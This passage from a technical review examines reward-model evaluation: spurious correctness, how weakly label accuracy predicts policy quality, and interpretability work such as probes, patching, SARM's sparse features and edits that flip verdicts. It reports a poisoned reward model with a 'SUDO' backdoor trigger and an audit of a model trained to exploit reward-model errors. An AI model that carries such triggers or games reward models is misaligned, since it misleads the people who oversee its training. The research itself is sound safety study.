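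### Did the wrong reasons damage the policy?

Lai and colleagues claim that high spurious correctness directly causes the damage to policies. Their main evidence is a correlation across seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B, each used to train the same initial policy. On HelpSteer3, the trained policy's average score correlated at 0.947 with the share of verdicts that were right for matching reasons, but at only 0.366 with label accuracy.

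The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the paper's HelpSteer3 figures give a correlation of 0.90 for matching reasons and 0.81 for label accuracy, and six models are too few to tell those correlations apart. RRM-32B also differs from the other six in more than its reasons, since they are all Qwen3 models, like the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a shared lineage between the policy and the reward model is an important factor in how well this kind of training works, so RRM-32B may have done badly partly because it comes from a different family.

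One comparison in the table goes against the claim. Training Qwen3-14B with labels alone raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained against it scored slightly higher (59.4 against 59.1). The 0.3 difference may be noise, but if the explanation were right, the score should have visibly declined.

The two trained versions of Qwen3-8B provide better evidence. Their label accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on every dataset, so accuracy on those datasets can't account for the 2.1-point difference between the policies trained against them. The comparison is less clear for the larger model, because training on reasons also raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 88.1% to 92.0%.

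Even the Qwen3-8B comparison doesn't show that wrong written reasons caused harm. The policy received only +1 or −1 and never saw the reasons, so the reasons could affect it only through how the reward model judged its new answers. Like Wang and colleagues' experiment, the comparison also lacks a control that separates the effect of better reasons from that of the extra information in the references.

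### Whose reasons the references contain

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it combined comments from several annotators and was instructed to follow the majority and to put objective errors ahead of tone and style. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it received only the prompt, the two responses and the label, and had to explain why the labelled response was better, so those reasons are not the annotators' own. If an annotator chose carelessly, Gemini still had to justify the choice, and a reward model that agreed with the label but gave a different reason would count as spuriously correct.

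Gemini 3 Pro also did the matching in the evaluation, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested: 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. A low rate is to be expected when a model judges its own way of explaining things. But the measure doesn't only reflect similarity to Gemini, because the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates on HelpSteer3, at 11.7% and 12.5%. On PPE-Preference, Gemini's label accuracy was only 62.7%, below RRM-32B's 65.1%, so its near-perfect reasons there did not come with better predictions of people's choices.

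To check how well Gemini matched reasons, people repeated the matching for 53 HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly. Gemini's F1 score against their decisions was 0.904. F1 combines the share of Gemini's positive decisions that were right with the share of true positives it found. If a match counts as positive and about 60% of pairs match, always answering "match" would score 0.75, clearly below Gemini's score. The check covered one reward model and one dataset, and it tested the comparison of reasons, not whether the references gave people's real reasons. During training, a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, replaced Gemini as the matcher, with an F1 score of 0.84 against Gemini's decisions on HelpSteer3.

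### How well label accuracy predicts the policy

Earlier studies disagree about how far developers can rely on label accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive relationship between label accuracy and policy performance, and found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested how well several measures predicted people's preferences between chatbots after DPO training, and label accuracy predicted them best. A reward model's results in its weakest areas also seemed to predict better than its average, as one would expect if a policy exploits the areas where the reward model's scores are least accurate.

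Part of the disagreement may come from how developers use the reward model. In a comparison of 113 reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* strongly predicted how well each one chose among several responses. That task stays close to the original language model's outputs, while training can move the policy much further from them.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability ½ and a bad one otherwise. Training pushes it towards the good answer with a strength of ½ × ½ × the difference in score. A reward model that scores the answers 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but the push is a hundred times weaker than with one that scores them 1 and 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that low accuracy and low variance in the scores can each hurt training. Training against the reward model with the most variable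 scores raised that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the initial policy, which a single accuracy figure can't capture.

Having the judge reason before its verdict doesn't necessarily produce a better policy either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing that did this and others that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched settings, a larger gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained against the verdict-only judges.

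When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the best policy trained against the reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803, compared with 961 for the verdict-only judge. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess, and on the usual scale this gap means the verdict-only judge's policy would win about 71% of comparisons. The reasoning judge's policy then fell to 501 by the end of the run, so the gold judge would rate that policy's best version above its last in about 85% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall.

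Reasoning may not have caused the difference, because the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges learned by imitating labels. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model that had learned by imitation, so it may share more preferences with judges of that type. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

There is also strong evidence that label accuracy is a poor guide to how well reward models that adapt to individual users perform, at least when they steer a language model without training it. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) added the reward model's score to the language model's log-probability for each possible next token. They measured policy accuracy, the share of pairs in which this combined score ranked the user's preferred response higher. The methods' rankings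 by label accuracy and by policy accuracy agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.08 to 0.31 on summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Each comparison involved only about eight methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

Policy accuracy is measured on existing responses, so Rezk and colleagues also tested what the language model writes. They had it produce titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, a reward model with 85.0% label accuracy and one with 65.6% both led to a word-overlap score of 45.1. The score without any reward model was 44.9, so neither had much effect on quality. The method requires reward models to score unfinished text, which most of them never saw in training, and this may partly explain the failure.

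The reward models' scores did not reveal a problem. The more accurate of the two scored the titles it had steered above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time. Another, designed to score text token by token, always scored its own titles higher, although they overlapped less with the researchers' titles than the unsteered ones did.

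## Looking inside reward models for the features they use

In the correctness-and-length example, the reward model's weights are c on correctness and 3c on length. Anyone can see from the weights alone that length counts for too much, without finding a pair in which the correct answer is shorter. Real reward models have millions or billions of unlabelled weights, but researchers can look for features in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Behavioural tests detect only the features that researchers thought to vary. Studying activations could reveal others and help predict scores on text unlike anything in the tests.

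### Reading a feature is not the same as using it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a reward model uses correctness. They might show that they can read correctness from its activations, that correctness contributes to the score, or that changing the model's internal representation of correctness changes the score as predicted. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

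Researchers look for a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a frozen model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the reward model may not use it when scoring. The probe may also have learned to detect a different property. For example, a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting length if every correct answer in its training data is longer than the incorrect one.

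Contributions to the score are easiest to calculate at the last step of a scalar reward model, where the score is w · h, the dot product of learned weights w and final activations h. Researchers can split h into the parts that different network components produced, then take the dot product of each part with w to get that component's contribution. If w = (2, 0), a feature stored entirely in the second number of h adds nothing to the score, even though researchers can read it perfectly from h.

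Researchers usually test whether a component affects a model's output with activation patching, which *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts with probing. They run the model on a text and on an altered version. They then run it on the original text again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the altered run. Suppose a correct answer scores 3.0 and a version with an error scores 1.0. If patching one component lowers the correct answer's score to 2.4, that component accounts for 0.6 of the 2.0-point difference.

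In practice, one of the last two claims can be true without the other. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for this kind of analysis, and its first application covered two openly available reward models. The components' contributions did not predict the effects of patching in either model. A plausible reason is redundancy. If a component contributes 0.8 points and researchers replace its output, other components might make up 0.7 of those points.

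### Probing for six qualities

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of probes called MRMBench. They froze each reward model and trained a single layer of weights to predict from h how a response had been rated for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. Each probe had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

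When each quality had two possible labels, the best reward model averaged 79.6%, and a baseline built on the same Llama model averaged 75.2%. The gap was widest for harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%) and only about 3 points for correctness (72.6% against 69.4%). The paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline had any preference training. If it had none, most of what the probes detected was in the language model before preference training.

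High accuracy can also mislead. Probes on five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. That would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it, without picking up any information about complexity.

To check whether probe accuracy matters in practice, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs each, then used each model to train a policy. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. But more preference data probably improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward models used the qualities the probes could detect.

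They also tried to identify which qualities a particular score relies on. For each quality, they grouped responses into clusters, such as harmful and harmless ones, and measured how far a new response's h lay from the centre of each. They took a short distance to mean that the score relied on that quality. However, the reward model uses h only through w · h, and the distance calculation doesn't involve w, so it measures how closely the response resembles those in a cluster, not how much the score relies on the quality.

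The distances were still useful for choosing which responses to train on. The trained policy won 62.5% of comparisons when the researchers skipped policy updates on responses far from every cluster, compared with about 57% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. The reward model probably scores responses unlike the familiar clusters inaccurately, whatever features it uses.

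In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues applied probes to language models already trained on feedback. The probes used a sparse version of the activations to estimate what feedback a text would have received, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true feedback. This tests how accurately feedback can be read from the trained language model, but doesn't show what the reward model's score depends on.

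### Regressing scores on labelled features

Researchers can also estimate contributions without opening the model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

score = α(prompt) + Σ β(feature) × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error.

The α term accounts for differences between prompts. Each β estimates how much higher a response scores if it has the corresponding feature, holding the other labelled features constant.

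They compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only the later model's training data included HH-RLHF, alongside other datasets. The earlier model scored harmless responses 0.85 lower than harmful ones, while the later model scored them 2.09 higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The change of sign is good evidence that training on these labels taught the model something connected with harm. But β also reflects any trait, such as an apologetic opening, that tends to accompany harmless text and isn't among the other 18 features. The features are only as reliable as GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when a different language model assigned them.

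The later reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs wrongly. Revel and colleagues compared its errors with GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, on the pairs where it had one. GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those both ranked wrongly. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from careless or unusual labels. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also be making the same mistakes in predicting what people want.

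A rewriting test came closer to establishing cause and effect. Another language model changed the style of 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features tracked, only positive tone had a clear effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

### A score made of sparse features

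SARM, the reward model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, propose, has the features built into the calculation of its score. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe preference data, but SARM uses one as part of the reward model itself. It computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and r = Σ zᵢwᵢ.

Here x is the list of activations for the last token of the response, taken from the middle of a language model. W and b are parameters of the sparse autoencoder, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining value zᵢ is the strength of one feature, and wᵢ is that feature's weight in the score. For Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

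The researchers first trained the autoencoder on 50 million passages of web text so that its decoder could reconstruct x from z. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and froze the part of the autoencoder that computes z. Finally, they trained the lower half of the language model and the weights wᵢ on Skywork preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

To interpret the features, GPT-4o read texts that activated each one and described what those texts had in common. It described feature 60427 as ethical considerations and feature 17289 as harmful actions and advice. The features' weights are +0.000706 and −0.000877. If a response activated them at 1,000 and 500 (made-up values), they would contribute +0.71 and −0.44, a total of +0.27.

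In SARM, each feature's contribution to the score is exact, because the score is the sum of these contributions. The descriptions of the features are less reliable. Preference training changed the lower half of the language model while the autoencoder stayed frozen, so training could route any useful signal through an existing feature, changing what that feature represents. GPT-4o described the features after this training, which helps, but it saw only a limited set of texts.

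SARM showed no visible loss of accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model built on a Llama model of the same size. Most of the lead came from questions with several equally good answers (79.6 against 71.7), and SARM was slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2). Replacing the autoencoder with untrained weights of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The researchers did not test the same half-sized language model with an ordinary output layer, so it's unclear whether the sparse features improved accuracy or merely did not reduce it.

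### What the steering test adds

Steering means changing a feature inside a model to see how the output changes. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety features in a reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning preference data. Zhang, Shi and colleagues used its method to find the feature most strongly associated with safe responses, then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. They show this in graphs but don't give the size of the shift or its effect on label accuracy.

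Part of this result was certain in advance, because multiplying wᵢ by a constant c changes the score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ. Tripling a weight of 0.0007 must therefore add 1.4 points when the activation is 1,000. The researchers could not know in advance which responses would activate the feature. The unaffected group included the rejected responses to the same safety prompts, so the feature distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones and doesn't just detect a dangerous subject.

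It could still do so by detecting how a refusal is worded. Scoring plainly worded refusals and harmful answers that begin with an apology would show whether the feature responds to content or phrasing.

### Features behind flipped verdicts

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* works in the opposite direction, starting from wrong verdicts and looking for the features behind them. It covers four reward models: two recent Skywork models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and a model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted by poisoning 10% of its training examples. The researchers took pairs that a model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking with three kinds of edit:

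- Paraphrase: they found the five tokens in each response with the most influence on the score, had GPT-4o reword the text there, and repeated this up to 15 times until the ranking flipped.
- Added comment: they appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.
- Trigger: for the corrupted model only, they inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt, which its poisoned training had linked to reversed preferences.

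The paper does not report any check with people of whether the edits changed human preferences, and some may have. One paraphrase turned a sympathetic reply about drinking into one that begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". An annotator might also reasonably mark down a response that includes a warning about its own safety.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations to find the responsible features. They then switched off the 200 features whose average activation rose most after the edits. They also tried a learned correction, a second score computed from all the features and added to the original score.

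The table shows the results for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The two "restored" columns cover only pairs that the edits had flipped, so accuracy on them was 0% before the repair. Accuracy on the unedited pairs was 100%, also because of how the pairs were selected.

| Reward model | Edit | Correct verdicts flipped | Restored by switching off features | Restored by learned correction | Unedited pairs still right with features off |
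|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Paraphrase | 41.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% | 85.8% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Added comment | 36.0% | 25.2% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Paraphrase | 37.8% | 44.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Added comment | 33.1% | 60.5% | 95.2% | 74.8% |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 53.2% | 25.5% | 65.3% | 92.3% |
| Beaver-7B | Added comment | 76.0% | 39.3% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
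| Corrupted model | Paraphrase | 30.7% | 35.4% | 26.6% | 84.8% |
| Corrupted model | Added comment | 26.6% | 50.4% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| Corrupted model | Trigger | 92.5% | 95.1% | 21.3% | 95.6% |

Beaver-7B ranked only 53.0% of the original pairs correctly, so many of the verdicts that the edits flipped were probably lucky guesses.

The learned correction often restored more verdicts than switching features off, but it is weaker evidence about the reward model because it adds another model's output and leaves the original computation unchanged. Its success shows that the features contain information about the edits, as a probe could. Switching features off tests whether the reward model's score depends on them.

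As a control on the corrupted model, switching off 200 random features instead of the selected ones restored 14.1% of the verdicts flipped by the trigger, compared with 95.1% for the selected features. For added comments, the figures were 27.0% and 50.4%. For paraphrases, they were 34.8% and 35.4%, so the choice of features made almost no difference. The paraphrasing stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, so many pairs probably had almost equal scores, and almost any change to the model could flip some of them back.

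The features also depended partly on which model wrote the paraphrases. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier using the autoencoder's features told flipped pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy when GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The same classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% on Claude's paraphrases, so it had apparently learned something about GPT-4o's style as well as about instability.

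### What the autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and whatever it misses can still affect the score. In the instability study, switching off features means replacing the original activations with

reconstruction − contribution of the selected features,

so the reward model also loses everything the autoencoder failed to capture. For the Qwen3-based model, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to 59.6% when the researchers switched off the features they had selected on paraphrases. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, but on safety it rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.1%.

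The autoencoder was trained only on HH-RLHF dialogues, so it may have reconstructed safety conversations well but mathematics badly, which could explain the drop. Switching off the features could also explain it. Running the reward model on the reconstruction with no features switched off would separate the two explanations.

SARM avoids this problem because its score depends only on the features. But that makes SARM a different reward model from the ones developers normally use, so its features don't explain how an ordinary Skywork model computes its scores.

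### An audit with a known answer

Tien and colleagues could recognise the errors in their saliency maps because they knew the robots' true reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained an objective into a language model, so they too knew what to look for. They taught the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit errors that this training had not rewarded, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour.

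Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. This is some evidence that internal features can help uncover a planted objective, but the teams combined several methods, and they examined a policy, not a reward model. A comparable test for reward models would train several on labels with different known causes and ask auditors to match each model to its cause. The corrupted model in the instability study is a simple case of this, since the researchers knew that "SUDO" was the trigger.

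### When a feature's name is wrong

A feature's name is a guess based on the texts that activate it. In SARM, one sentence about reusable code strongly activates two features, one named for calculations and programming and the other for general advice. A polite closing line that offers further help also activates the feature for ethical considerations, and a joke about customers in a bar activates the one for derogatory content. Either GPT-4o's descriptions are too narrow, or the features mix several ideas.

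Feature names that refer to truth or correctness need particular care. The calculations feature has a positive weight and responds to phrases that introduce a final answer, but a wrong solution can contain the same phrases. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small reward model from the features of an ordinary chat model, choosing those that were active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the leading features included "Negation or disagreement" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". A true answer to such a question often contradicts the premise, so a reward model could do well by favouring disagreement without checking any facts.

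Suppose researchers find a feature they want to call correctness. They could write four versions of an answer and compare how strongly each activates the feature:

| Answer | If the feature follows correctness | If the feature follows confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 8 | 8 |
| Right and hesitant | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary data, most right answers may also be confident, so the texts that activate the feature most strongly would look the same whether it follows correctness or confidence. If it follows correctness, the researchers could switch it off and check whether the reward model still scores right answers above wrong ones.

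Among these studies, SARM comes closest to showing that a reward model uses a human reason. Annotators plausibly care about safety, one of SARM's features separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and that feature's contribution to the score is known exactly. The instability study has a stronger causal test because it compares the selected features with random ones, but its clearest result concerns a planted trigger that no person would give as a reason.

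Zhang, Shi and colleagues checked SARM's features against preference labels and GPT-4o's descriptions, not against the reasons annotators gave for their preferences. The written comments in HelpSteer3 would make that comparison possible. For each pair of responses, researchers could identify the features that contribute most to the preferred response's lead in reward and ask people whether those features match the annotators' comments. They could then remove the matching features and see whether the lead shrinks more than when they remove other features with equally large activations.
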